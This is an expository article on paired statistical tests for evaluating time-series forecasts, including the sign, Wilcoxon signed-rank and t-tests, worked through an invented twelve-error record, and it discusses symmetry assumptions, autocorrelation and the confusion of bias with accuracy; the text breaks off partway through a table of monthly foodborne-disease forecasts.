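# Paired statistical tests in time-series forecast evaluation

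## Forecast records, errors and the questions a paired test can answer

A paired statistical test assesses the differences between numbers that belong together, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after a drug, or a forecast and the value that later came in. People who evaluate time-series forecasts use paired tests to check whether a forecast runs systematically high or low, and whether one forecast is more accurate than another. Three tests are common. The sign test counts the positive differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account the relative sizes of the differences. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, compares the average accuracy of two forecasts. The sign and signed-rank tests come from general statistics, where pairs are usually unrelated to one another. Neighbouring months of a time series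 are usually related, which causes much of the difficulty in using paired tests to evaluate forecasts.

### The record and its errors

A forecast record lists past forecasts next to the actual values for the same dates. The shared dates make a small, consistent error easier to detect. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in February and 300 in December, and its forecast is 5 too low every month. A test that treats the forecasts and sales as unrelated samples has to detect a gap of 5 among swings of 200. Subtracting each month's forecast from its sales removes the swings, which appear in both, and leaves an error of 5 every month.

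The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster issues a forecast, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods from there to the target date. Writing y(t) for the observed value at date t and f(t) for the forecast of it, issued at date t − h, the forecast error is

e(t) = y(t) − f(t).

When the error is the actual value minus the forecast, a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Wang and Hyndman (2024) use this convention in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, but some textbooks subtract in the reverse order (one example is *Error measures*, a chapter of an online book on demand forecasting), so a claim of "positive bias" is ambiguous unless the sign convention is known. Wang and Hyndman also point out that the error of an h-step forecast becomes available only h periods after the forecast is issued. The newest complete row of a record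 therefore has an origin at least h periods old.

*Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes two ways of producing a forecast record, fixed-origin and rolling-origin evaluation. With a fixed origin, the forecaster forecasts each of the next twelve months from one date, so every row has a different horizon. With a rolling origin, the forecaster moves forward a month at a time and forecasts the same distance ahead each time. The paired tests here mostly concern rolling records at one horizon, where the rows are at least the same kind of forecast.

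The running example is such a record, and it is invented: twelve monthly errors of a two-month-ahead forecast, with numbers that are easy to work by hand. In date order they are

9, 11, 12, 8, 4, 10, 6, −1, −5, 2, −3, 7.

The errors sum to 60, so the mean error is 5, meaning outcomes were on average 5 above the forecast. Bias is a non-zero average error, and the mean of the record is an estimate of it. Without their minus signs, the errors total 78, which gives a mean absolute error of 6.5. The squares sum to 650, so the mean squared error is 54.17 and its root is 7.36, higher than 6.5 because squaring gives large misses more weight. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) shows that mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias. Here that is 29.17 + 25, so with hindsight, adding 5 to every forecast would have removed nearly half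 of the squared error.

Absolute and squared error are both examples of a loss, the penalty L(e) that an evaluator attaches to an error. Diebold and Lopez insist that the right loss depends on the decision the forecast serves, and that rankings can change with it. Hewamalage and colleagues describe an unfair version of this in machine-learning papers, which score every method by absolute error when only the proposed method had absolute error as its training target. To compare two forecasts of the same series, the evaluator takes the loss differential

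d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t)),

the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 on the same date. If forecast 1 misses a month by 9 and forecast 2 misses it by 4, the differential is 81 − 16 = 65 under squared loss and 5 under absolute loss. Positive values favour forecast 2.

### Three questions

An analyst can run the same signed-rank routine on a column of errors, a column of loss differentials, or a column with one number per series. The software returns a p-value in the same format each time, but the hypothesis being tested is different.

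A paired test on forecast errors pairs each forecast with its outcome and tests whether the errors are centred on zero. A rejection suggests that the forecast is biased, but a biased forecast can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. For example, a forecast that is 5 too low every month has smaller errors than one that is alternately 10 too high and 10 too low.

When the column contains loss differentials, the question is whether one forecast is more accurate than another on the same outcomes. Each pair consists of the two forecasts' losses on one date, measured against the same outcome. A second forecast is always necessary because the raw size of one forecast's errors is hard to interpret alone. Diebold and Lopez give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around zero. The best linear forecast under squared loss is zero every time, although it looks nothing like the series.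 Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series that moves by an unpredictable step each period, and forecast it with the naive method, which repeats the last observed value. In a plot, the naive forecast follows the series closely, one step late, and it is the best possible forecast for such a series. Its root mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Without the naive score for comparison, an evaluator could not see that the neural network added nothing.

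The remaining question is whether one method beats another across many series. A company with 400 products wants to know which method to use for the 401st, and a long record on a single product barely helps. Each pair consists of the two methods' average losses on one series, so the number of observations is the number of series, however many dates each contains. Series also come in different units, so if the test used raw differences in squared error, the largest products would dominate the result. Diebold and Lopez describe one remedy, Theil's U, which divides a forecast's mean squared error by that of the naive random-walk forecast on the same series. A value below 1 means the forecast improved on repeating the last value, whether the product sells in tens or thousands. The choice of series matters as much as the test, and Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that compare methods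 on a few series picked more or less at random.

### What a test reports

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a specific claim about the process behind the data. The analyst assumes the claim is true and checks how badly the data fit it. When testing for bias, the null is usually that the errors have a mean or median of zero. When comparing accuracy, it is usually that the loss differential has a mean or median of zero.

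The sign test can be done by hand on the twelve errors, nine of which are positive and three negative. If each error were equally likely to fall on either side of zero, independently of the others, the signs would behave like twelve tosses of a fair coin. Nine or more heads turn up in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences. Counting equally extreme results in the other direction doubles that to 598, or 0.146 of the total. This is the p-value, the probability, under the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published for the American Statistical Association, gives essentially this definition.

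The p-value is very commonly misread as the probability that the forecast is unbiased. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests the whole set of assumptions, not only the null hypothesis. For time series, this point matters more than the misreading. The coin-tossing calculation assumes independent signs, so if the signs come in runs, a small p-value may reflect the runs rather than a bias.

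An analyst who works at the 5% level rejects the null when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With twelve errors, the sign test rejects only when ten or more fall on the same side, which happens 3.9% of the time under the null (158 sequences out of 4,096). This rate of false rejection is the test's size, and it should equal the stated level. A size slightly below that level, as here, makes the test a little conservative, but a size of 20% at a stated level of 5% would make its rejections much less trustworthy.

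Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. If four in five errors are positive in the long run, a bias most users would want to know about, ten or more of twelve independent errors will be positive about 56% of the time. The sign test therefore misses this bias in nearly half of such records, so the p-value of 0.146 is weak evidence that the forecast is unbiased.

To build a confidence interval, a range of plausible answers, the analyst subtracts a trial constant from every error, reruns the test, and repeats this with other constants, keeping those that the test does not reject. At the 5% level, the sign test on this record gives an interval from −1 to 10 for the median error. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true median in at least 95% of repeated uses. Greenland and colleagues warn that this percentage describes the procedure over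 many uses, not a single interval. An interval also shows the size of an effect, which a p-value does not. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both find a difference of 3, but the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003 because the standard errors are 2 and 1.

### Errors from an optimal forecast

Before anyone can call a pattern in the errors suspicious, they need to know what the errors of a faultless forecast would look like. Such errors are not zero, and beyond one step ahead they need not be independent either. Diebold and Lopez derive their behaviour for a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of a series at different dates. A theorem of Herman Wold lets one write any such series, apart from components that its own past predicts perfectly, as a mean plus a weighted sum of shocks,

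y(t) = μ + u(t) + b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + …,

where u(t) is the part of the value at date t that no linear forecast from the past could have caught. The shocks have mean zero and variance σ², and are uncorrelated with each other. The best linear forecast under squared loss includes every shock up to the forecast origin and sets the later ones to zero. Its error is therefore made up of the shocks that arrive after the origin:

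e(t) = u(t) + b₁u(t−1) + … + bₕ₋₁u(t−h+1).

Four properties follow.

1. The errors have mean zero, because every shock does.
2. One step ahead, the errors have no autocorrelation. Each is a single shock, and the shocks are uncorrelated.
3. At horizon h, errors may have autocorrelation up to lag h − 1 and none beyond, since errors h or more periods apart have no shock in common.
4. The error variance, σ²(1 + b₁² + … + bₕ₋₁²), does not fall as the horizon grows, because each further step adds a term that cannot be negative.

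The correlation stops at lag h − 1 because a good forecaster uses any known error that helps to predict a later one. A forecaster predicting March in January already knows January's error and can use it to remove any correlation with March's. February's error is not yet known, so its correlation with March's can remain.

These properties apply under squared loss. A shop that loses more from empty shelves than from unsold stock does better to forecast high, so its errors should not average zero. Diebold and Lopez also note that uncorrelated errors need not be independent, since calm and volatile periods can persist even when the direction of the next error is unpredictable. Stationarity is less essential to the third property. Wang and Hyndman derive a similar expression for a general nonstationary autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier ones through a rule that may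 change over time. Their expression has the same h shocks plus a remainder that is zero when the rule is linear.

Two-month-ahead forecasts issued every month give a simple example of errors sharing a shock. Suppose a large new customer arrives in March and permanently adds 6 to monthly sales. The forecaster issued the March forecast in January and the April forecast in February, before the customer arrived, so this one shock raises both errors by 6. The forecaster issues the May forecast in March, already knowing about the customer.

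For a naive forecast of a random walk two months ahead, the error for March is the sum of the February and March shocks, and the error for April is the sum of the March and April shocks. If each shock has variance σ², each error has variance 2σ² and the covariance between them is σ², so their correlation is exactly one half. At horizon h, errors j periods apart have a correlation of (h − j)/h for j < h, so neighbouring errors in monthly forecasts a year ahead have a correlation of 11/12.

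Economists encountered this problem early with exchange rates, where the market's forward rate serves as a forecast of the future spot rate. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) credits Hansen and Hodrick (1980) with observing that forecast errors are serially correlated when the sampling interval is shorter than the forecast interval. *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, uses weekly observations of 15-day, 30-day and 90-day forward rates. Weekly sampling makes the sample as large as possible, but at 90 days each forecast period overlaps the next twelve.

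The twelve-error record has the same structure on a smaller scale. If the forecast were optimal, thirteen monthly shocks would account for all twelve errors, and eleven of those shocks would each enter two errors. The first seven errors are all positive, which could mean that the forecast runs low or that a few large shocks each entered two errors. The coin-tossing p-value of 0.146 does not account for the second possibility.

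## How the signed-rank test works and what it assumes

The sign test gave the twelve errors a p-value of 0.146 using only their signs. It ignored their sizes, although the three negative errors (−1, −5 and −3) are small and the four largest errors, 9 to 12, are all positive. The signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, weights each error by its rank in absolute size. People now usually choose it because their data are not normally distributed, but according to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026), Wilcoxon's aim was to simplify calculation before computers.

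### The calculation

The steps are the same for a column of forecast errors and for a column of loss differentials.

1. Drop every difference that equals zero, and call the number left n.
2. Rank the rest by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. Call the sum W⁺.
4. Compare W⁺ with the values it would take if the sign of every difference were the toss of a fair coin.

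In the twelve-error record, the absolute errors happen to be the whole numbers from 1 to 12, each occurring once, so each error's rank equals its absolute size. The negative errors have ranks 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, and the ranks of the positive errors sum to 69. The two sums always add up to n(n+1)/2, here 78, so either one determines the other. For this record, the statistical language R would report 69, and the Python scientific library SciPy would report 9 because its two-sided test returns the smaller sum, but the p-value is the same.

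For step 4, the analyst holds the twelve sizes fixed and lets each sign come out positive or negative with probability one half, independently of the others. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of signs, the same ones that the sign test uses, but each now has a rank sum attached. The question is how many patterns have negative ranks adding up to 9 or less. A pattern amounts to a choice of which ranks are negative, so this means counting the sets of different whole numbers with a small total. Eight sets add up to exactly 9:

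9, 8+1, 7+2, 6+3, 5+4, 6+2+1, 5+3+1, 4+3+2.

The observed set of ranks is 5, 3 and 1, which total 9. The numbers of sets with totals of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, or 33 in all. The one-sided p-value is therefore 33/4,096, or 0.008. Including the equally extreme patterns in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 66/4,096, or 0.016.

Listing patterns soon becomes impossible, since fifty differences have about 10¹⁵ of them, but a recursion avoids the listing. Let c(n, s) be the number of sets drawn from the ranks 1 to n that add up to s. Each set either leaves out rank n or contains it, so

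c(n, s) = c(n−1, s) + c(n−1, s−n).

Longer records can also use a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, rank r enters W⁺ with probability one half, so it contributes r/2 to the mean and r²/4 to the variance. Summing over the ranks from 1 to n gives

mean of W⁺ = n(n+1)/4, variance of W⁺ = n(n+1)(2n+1)/24.

For n = 12, the mean is 39 and the variance is 162.5. The observed rank sum of 69 is 30 above the mean, or 2.35 standard deviations, so the normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.019, compared with the exact value of 0.016. The approximation can be much closer. *Sign-Rank Test ST551 Lecture 14*, a set of university statistics course slides, gives an example with twelve differences and a rank sum of 66, where the exact and approximate p-values are both 0.0342. SciPy computes the exact p-value by default for up to 50 differences if there are no zeros or ties, so a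 short record rarely needs the approximation.

Analysts used to look up the result in a printed table, and such tables are still a useful check. For twelve differences, Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* gives cut-offs of 14 at the 5% level, 10 at the 2% level and 8 at the 1% level, and the test rejects when the smaller rank sum is below the cut-off. A sum of 9 therefore has a p-value between 1% and 2%. Because rank sums change in whole steps, the size of the test cannot be exactly 5%. Rejecting for sums of 13 or less gives a size of 4.2%, and including 14 would raise it to 5.2%. Geyer (2026), in *Fuzzy Rank Tests and Confidence Intervals*, calls the ordinary procedures "conservative-exact" for this reason. The size can be exactly 5% only if borderline cases are decided at random or the test gives a range of p-values instead of one.

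### Zeros, ties and rounding

Forecasts of small whole numbers, such as daily sales of a slow product, are often exactly right, so zeros are common in their error records. Wilcoxon's rule discards them. In 1959 John Pratt proposed including the zeros in the ranking and then leaving their ranks out of the sum. Suppose the running record had a thirteenth month with an error of zero. Under Wilcoxon's rule the p-value stays at 0.016. Under Pratt's rule the zero takes rank 1 and every other error moves up a place, so the negative ranks become 2, 4 and 6. Of the 4,096 patterns, 39 now have a negative sum of 12 or less, and the p-value rises to 0.019.

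The choice of rule makes little difference with one zero but matters with many. If a forecaster had 88 perfect months as well as the twelve imperfect ones, Wilcoxon's rule would still give a p-value of 0.016, while Pratt's would give 0.042. SciPy offers both rules, along with a third that splits the zeros' ranks between the two sides, and it discards zeros by default. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, report that textbooks and software consistently recommend deletion, and they argue that deletion often conflicts with the purpose of the analysis. *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compares Wilcoxon's and Pratt's rules in large samples and finds that each is more powerful in some situations. An analyst with more than a few zeros should report how many there were and which rule the software applied.

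Tied differences share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. If the error of 4 in the record had been 5, the errors 5 and −5 would share ranks 4 and 5, and each would get 4.5. Ties change the set of possible rank sums, so the standard tables and the recursion above no longer apply. For a short record, a computer can still find an exact p-value by going through all the sign patterns with the shared ranks, which SciPy does for up to 13 differences. For more than 13, SciPy uses an adjusted normal approximation and warns that it may not be very accurate.

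Floating-point rounding can also break ties that should exist. In a four-pair example in SciPy's documentation, three differences should have an absolute value of 0.05, but the computed values differ at about the seventeenth decimal place. They therefore receive different ranks, and the one-sided p-value is 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Computing the differences first, rounding them, and passing the rounded values to the test avoids this problem.

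### The smallest p-value a record can give

The most extreme result possible is that all n differences have the same sign. One pattern in 2ⁿ does this in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

2/2ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

The smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is 0.125 for four pairs, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*, a help page from the statistical software maker GraphPad, notes that the test therefore has no power at the 5% level with five or fewer pairs. A company whose five annual forecasts were all far too low could not get a significant result from it. A one-sided test on five pairs can reach 0.031, but it is valid only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the errors.

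The same limit applies to the sign test. With seven differences, the signed-rank test can reject at the 5% level even if one difference has the opposite sign from the rest, as long as it is the smallest or second smallest in absolute value (p ≤ 0.047). The sign test needs at least nine differences to reject with one opposite sign.

Unlike the signed-rank test, the paired t-test has no minimum p-value set by the sample size. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Five differences of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 give a t-statistic of 31.6 and a p-value far below 0.001. That p-value assumes the differences are roughly normally distributed, and five are too few to check that.

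### Three tests on the same differences

The twelve errors have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.64, so the standard error is 1.63, and the t-test gives t = 3.07 and a p-value of about 0.011. The signed-rank test gives a similar p-value, 0.016, but the sign test gives 0.146 because it ignores how small the negative errors are. If the three errors largest in magnitude had been the negative ones, the sign test would still give 0.146, but the signed-rank test would give about 0.68.

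Wilcoxon's 1945 paper includes an example with fifteen differences in height between cross-fertilized and self-fertilized corn plants. Thirteen of the differences are positive, but the signed-rank test gives a larger p-value than the sign test because the two negative differences are large, with ranks 10 and 14.

| Differences | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve forecast errors | 0.146 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
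| The same, with the error of 12 changed to 60 | 0.146 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Fifteen pairs of corn plants | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.050 |

The middle row shows how ranks limit the effect of outliers. If one very large order had turned the error of 12 into 60, the average error would have risen from 5 to 9, but the t-test would have given weaker evidence of bias, because the outlier increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean. The signed-rank result would not change, because the largest error has rank 12 in either case.

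Campbell and Ghysels (1995), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process*, compared the power of the t-test, the signed-rank test and the sign test on records of 20 simulated forecast errors, drawing 5,000 records from each of several distributions. When the errors were normal with a mean of 0.4 standard deviations, the best case for the t-test, the signed-rank test lost very little power and the sign test lost somewhat more. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme values, the signed-rank and sign tests were both clearly more powerful than the t-test. The same was true when the last five errors had sixteen times the variance of the first fifteen, a crude model of a forecaster whose market turns volatile.

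### Independence across dates

The p-values above do not account for dependence between errors. The sign and signed-rank tests treat all 4,096 sign patterns as equally likely, and the t-test's standard error is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. Neighbouring two-month-ahead errors generally share a shock, so long runs of one sign, like the seven positive errors at the start of the record, are more common than they would be under independence. The p-value of 0.016 therefore measures how surprising the record would be if its errors were independent.

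Ranking the differences does not remove the dependence between them. The independence assumption is easy to overlook because introductions to the signed-rank test tend to present it as the safe choice when the t-test's assumptions are in doubt. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* documents the same mistake in a different setting, where researchers apply the test to scores from overlapping splits of one dataset. These scores are positively correlated, so the test rejects true null hypotheses too often.

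Diebold and Lopez consider the independence requirement the main drawback of the sign and signed-rank tests, since even an optimal forecast does not guarantee it. But the calculation requires only that each sign be equally likely to be positive or negative given the sizes of all the errors and the other signs, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Changes in volatility satisfy this condition if they affect only the sizes of the errors, but correlated signs violate it.

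For the same reason, the test does not require normality or equal variances. An error from a turbulent month comes from a wider distribution than one from a quiet month, but if both distributions are symmetric about zero, each error is as likely to be positive as negative. The test holds the sizes of the errors fixed, so how those sizes arose does not matter.

### Symmetry about zero

The remaining assumption is that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are distributed symmetrically about zero, so that a difference of +8 is as likely as one of −8. The signed-rank test needs this symmetry, and not just the zero median that the sign test requires, because its result also depends on which side of zero the larger differences fall.

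Suppose a forecast is about 1 too low in four months out of five and about 4 too high in the fifth, so its average error is zero. In 100 such months, the 80 small positive errors take ranks 1 to 80, which sum to 3,240, and the 20 large negative errors take ranks 81 to 100, which sum to 1,810. Under the null hypothesis, the sum of the positive ranks has a mean of 2,525 and a standard deviation of 291. The observed sum is nearly 2.5 standard deviations above that mean, so the test rejects at the 5% level. It rejects because the large errors are four times the size of the small ones, but their average rank is only 2.2 times as high.

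This problem gets worse with more data, because the gap between the observed rank sum and its expected value grows in proportion to n², while the rank sum's standard deviation grows in proportion to n^1.5. After 400 months of the same forecast, the gap would be 4.9 standard deviations. The cause would be the asymmetry of the errors, since their mean is zero.

The null hypothesis of the test is a joint one, that the differences are symmetric and that their centre is zero. Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use the name "signed-rank test" for two different tests with the same statistic, and they propose separate names. One test takes the centre as known and tests symmetry, and the other assumes symmetry and tests the median. The procedure is commonly described as a test of the median, which *Sign-Rank Test ST551 Lecture 14* marks as incorrect unless the distribution is symmetric,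 in which case it is equally a test of the mean. The lecture adds that the t-test and the sign test can test the mean and the median, respectively, without assuming symmetry.

Whether an analyst should test the mean or the median of the errors depends on the loss. As Campbell and Ghysels note, a forecaster who minimizes absolute error aims to predict the median of the outcomes, so the errors of a good forecast will have a median of zero but, if they are skewed, a nonzero mean. The signed-rank test is unreliable for skewed errors even when their median is zero. In a further simulation, Campbell and Ghysels drew errors from a skewed distribution with a median of zero, and both the signed-rank test and the t-test rejected too often, the t-test because the mean was not zero. Only the sign test tests for a zero median without further conditions.

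Campbell and Ghysels's analysis of the Canadian federal budget shows how difficult it is to distinguish bias from skew in practice. For most budget items they had seventeen yearly errors, from 1976 to 1992. In several series, including transfers to governments and the overall deficit, regression tests indicated bias and the signed-rank test rejected its null hypothesis, but the sign test did not. Campbell and Ghysels concluded that these errors were asymmetric, not biased. They may be right, but the twelve-error record has the same split, and a real bias would also produce its large positive errors and small negative ones. The sign test often misses real biases in short records, so its failure to reject is weak evidence that skew explains the other tests' results.

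### Urbano's case against the test

Julián Urbano, an information retrieval researcher, argues that his field should stop using the signed-rank test. Researchers in the field compare two search systems on the same queries, take the difference in score on each query, and test whether the average difference is zero. About a quarter of papers at the field's conferences use the signed-rank test, usually on the grounds that scores are not normally distributed.

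He reviewed 25 statistics textbooks to find out where this habit came from. Eighteen describe non-parametric methods, the family to which the signed-rank test belongs, as making no assumptions. About half of the 25 never mention the symmetry condition. Most also overstate what the t-test assumes. They require normal data, although the test needs only the sample mean to be approximately normal, which the central limit theorem ensures as the sample grows for any distribution with a finite variance.

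Urbano simulated the signed-rank test and the t-test on differences with a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each combination of distribution and sample size. For heavy-tailed, discrete and multi-peaked distributions, both tests had rejection rates close to the stated 5% at sample sizes of 50 and above. With a skewed distribution, the signed-rank test rejected in 11.7% of samples of 50, 62.9% of samples of 500 and every sample of 5,000, while the t-test rejected in 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%.

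A single skewed distribution might be unrepresentative, so he ran a second set of simulations with several levels of skewness. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is zero for a symmetric distribution. He based the levels on 53,703 real pairs of search systems, in which the median absolute skewness was about 0.5 and the 75th percentile about 1. The table gives the percentage of false rejections at the 5% level.

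| Skewness | Signed-rank, n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | t-test, n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 15.6 | 84.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 45.2 | 100 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

This is strong evidence against using the signed-rank test to test a mean in large samples, where even skew too slight to notice in a histogram can make it unreliable. The problem is smaller in short records. At a skewness of 0.5 and 50 observations, the signed-rank test's error rate is about one percentage point too high, a minor error compared with what autocorrelation can cause. The t-test also loses its advantage when there are few observations. In samples of five, it rejected 8.4% of the time with the skewed distribution of the first experiment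 and 18.9% of the time at a skewness of 5. The signed-rank test never rejected at that sample size, because five pairs are too few for it to reject.

Urbano simulated no sample sizes between 5 and 50, the range that includes many forecast records. He measured only false rejections, not power, so his results do not contradict the gains that Campbell and Ghysels found for rank tests when the errors had outliers. He does not propose the t-test as a universal replacement. Resampling tests are a candidate, but he notes that nobody has yet tested them in the same way on skewed data.

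In contrast to Urbano, Javier Parapar and colleagues in the same field found in simulations that the signed-rank test kept to its stated level, and they recommended it. Urbano attributes their result to generating both systems' scores from the same model, which makes the differences symmetric by construction. This seems right, and it also shows when the test is safe. If two forecasts have the same distribution of losses and the labels "forecast 1" and "forecast 2" are interchangeable, their loss differentials are symmetric. The differentials may not be symmetric if one forecast makes steady small errors and the other makes rare large ones, even when the average losses are equal.

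Diebold and Lopez had taken a milder view, calling the rank-based and standard tests complementary. If the errors are independent and normal, the t-test is exact and no other test is more powerful. If they are independent but not normal, the t-test is still valid in large samples, while the sign and signed-rank tests are exact in small ones. After Urbano's results, fewer situations justify choosing the signed-rank test, but it still suits a short record of independent errors with occasional outliers, when there is some reason beyond the data to expect symmetry.

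The data alone can seldom provide that reason. The twelve errors have a skewness of −0.51, but a skewness estimated from twelve values has a standard error of about 0.6, so the errors are consistent with perfect symmetry and also with enough skew to make the test very unreliable in a long record.

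## Testing forecasts against the observed values: bias is not accuracy

A paired test of forecasts against observed values uses only the forecast errors. It can detect a forecast that runs consistently high or low, but its p-value does not measure how large the errors are.

Take a product that sells about 300 units a month and a forecast with these six errors:

1.1, −0.9, 0.8, −1.2, 1.0, −1.3.

The positive ranks sum to 8 out of a possible 21, and the two-sided p-value is 0.69. If every error were 100 times larger, the forecast would be 110 too low one month and 90 too high the next, and it would miss by an average of 105 units, about a third of sales. The p-value would still be 0.69, because the signs and ranks would not change. The t-test would also give the same p-value for both forecasts, because the mean error and its standard error would both be 100 times larger.

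Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) pointed out in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* that a lack of bias does not by itself show how accurate a forecast is. The forecast with the large errors has a mean squared error of 11,317. A test for bias can detect only the squared bias, which accounts for 69 of that.

### "No significant difference"

Analysts often conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that a forecast matches the observations. This confuses bias with accuracy, and it treats a failure to find bias as proof that there is none.

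Suppose five outcomes were all near 100 and the forecast errors were 47, 48, 50, 52 and 55, so the forecasts were about half of what they should have been. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.0625, the smallest value possible with five pairs, so no set of five forecasts, however bad, can fail the test at the 5% level. A sixth error of about the same size would lower the p-value to 0.031, and the forecasts would fail even though they were no worse than before.

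The twelve-error record shows the same pattern. Its first five errors (9, 11, 12, 8 and 4) average 8.8, and the forecast passes the test with p = 0.0625. By the twelfth month the mean error has fallen to 5, but the forecast fails with p = 0.016.

The chance that a biased forecast passes is one minus the power of the test, and power is low in short records. If the errors are normal and independent, with a bias of half their standard deviation, a t-test at the 5% level misses the bias in 71% of records with ten errors, 44% with twenty and 7% with fifty. A forecaster can therefore make a biased forecast more likely to pass by collecting less data. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, raised this objection to the way ecologists validated models of forest growth, where "no difference" was the usual null hypothesis.

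In a large sample, by contrast, an excellent forecast can fail the test because of a bias too small to matter. Shukla, Pachauri and colleagues (2026) provide a real case in *Machine learning-based prediction of soiling losses in photovoltaic modules*. They predicted the percentage of output that solar panels in Roorkee, India, lose to dust. They then used the signed-rank test to compare each model's predictions with the measured losses, and took p > 0.05 as a sign that the two matched.

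| Model | Root mean squared error on test data | Signed-rank p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking ensemble | 0.046 | 0.0083 |
| Neural network | 0.282 | 3 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Decision tree | 0.402 | 0.276 |
| Support vector machine | 0.442 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.466 | 0.428 |

The stacking ensemble, which combines several models, has by far the smallest errors but fails the signed-rank test, while the k-nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, has errors ten times as large and passes. Shukla and colleagues explained that their sample was large enough to make even the ensemble's median error of about 0.002 significant. They recommended the ensemble because of its small errors, which seems right, but the signed-rank test did not support that choice.

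Researchers often misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles in ten journals, each article discussing a non-significant result of its own. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles interpret the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

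### Tests that ignore the pairing

A different approach treats forecasts and outcomes as two samples and tests whether their distributions differ. Antonio Figueroa and Lahmiri (2026), in *Tuning Deep Learning for Predicting Aluminum Prices Under Different Sampling*, compared a neural network's price forecasts with the actual prices using a two-sample t-test for means, an F-test for variances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for whole distributions. Every p-value was above 0.05. But good forecasts should not have the same distribution as the outcomes, because they contain only the predictable part of the outcomes.

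The simplest example is a series in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus unpredictable noise:

y(t) = φy(t−1) + u(t), with φ between −1 and 1.

The best one-step forecast is φy(t−1), which has φ² times the variance of y because multiplying a series by φ multiplies its variance by φ². The noise accounts for the rest of the variance of y. With φ = 0.5, the best one-step forecast has a quarter of the variance of the outcomes, and the best two-step forecast has a sixteenth. With φ = 0, the series is pure noise and its best forecast is, as before, a constant, which has no variance.

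The same holds for other stationary series. The error of an optimal forecast is uncorrelated with the forecast, so the variance of the outcomes is the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. Diebold and Lopez describe Clive Granger and Paul Newbold's measure of how forecastable a series is, the variance of the optimal forecast divided by the variance of the outcomes. For an optimal forecast, an F-test for equal variances in effect tests whether this ratio is 1, which would mean that the series is perfectly predictable.

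In the example with φ = 0.5, a forecast that repeats the last value has the same variance as the outcomes, so it satisfies the null hypothesis of the F-test. The best forecast violates that null, but the mean squared error of the repeated-value forecast is a third larger. Shuffling the true outcomes into random order would give an even worse forecast. Its mean, variance and whole distribution would match those of the outcomes exactly, but its mean squared error would be about twice the variance of the series. A constant forecast equal to the mean would have half that error.

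Two-sample tests cannot detect the shuffling because they ignore which forecast belongs to which date. For the same reason, they often miss a consistent bias. *Application and comparison of ARIMA, LSTM, and ARIMA-LSTM models*, a study of foodborne disease in the Chinese province of Liaoning, lists the number of cases in each month of 2024 next to the forecast from a statistical model fitted to data up to 2023:

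| Month | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 232 | 277 | 45 |
| February | 275 | 182 | −93 |
| March | 471 | 421 | −50 |
| April | 595 | 593 | −2 |
| May | 802 | 845 | 43 |
| June | 966 | 1,281 | 315 |
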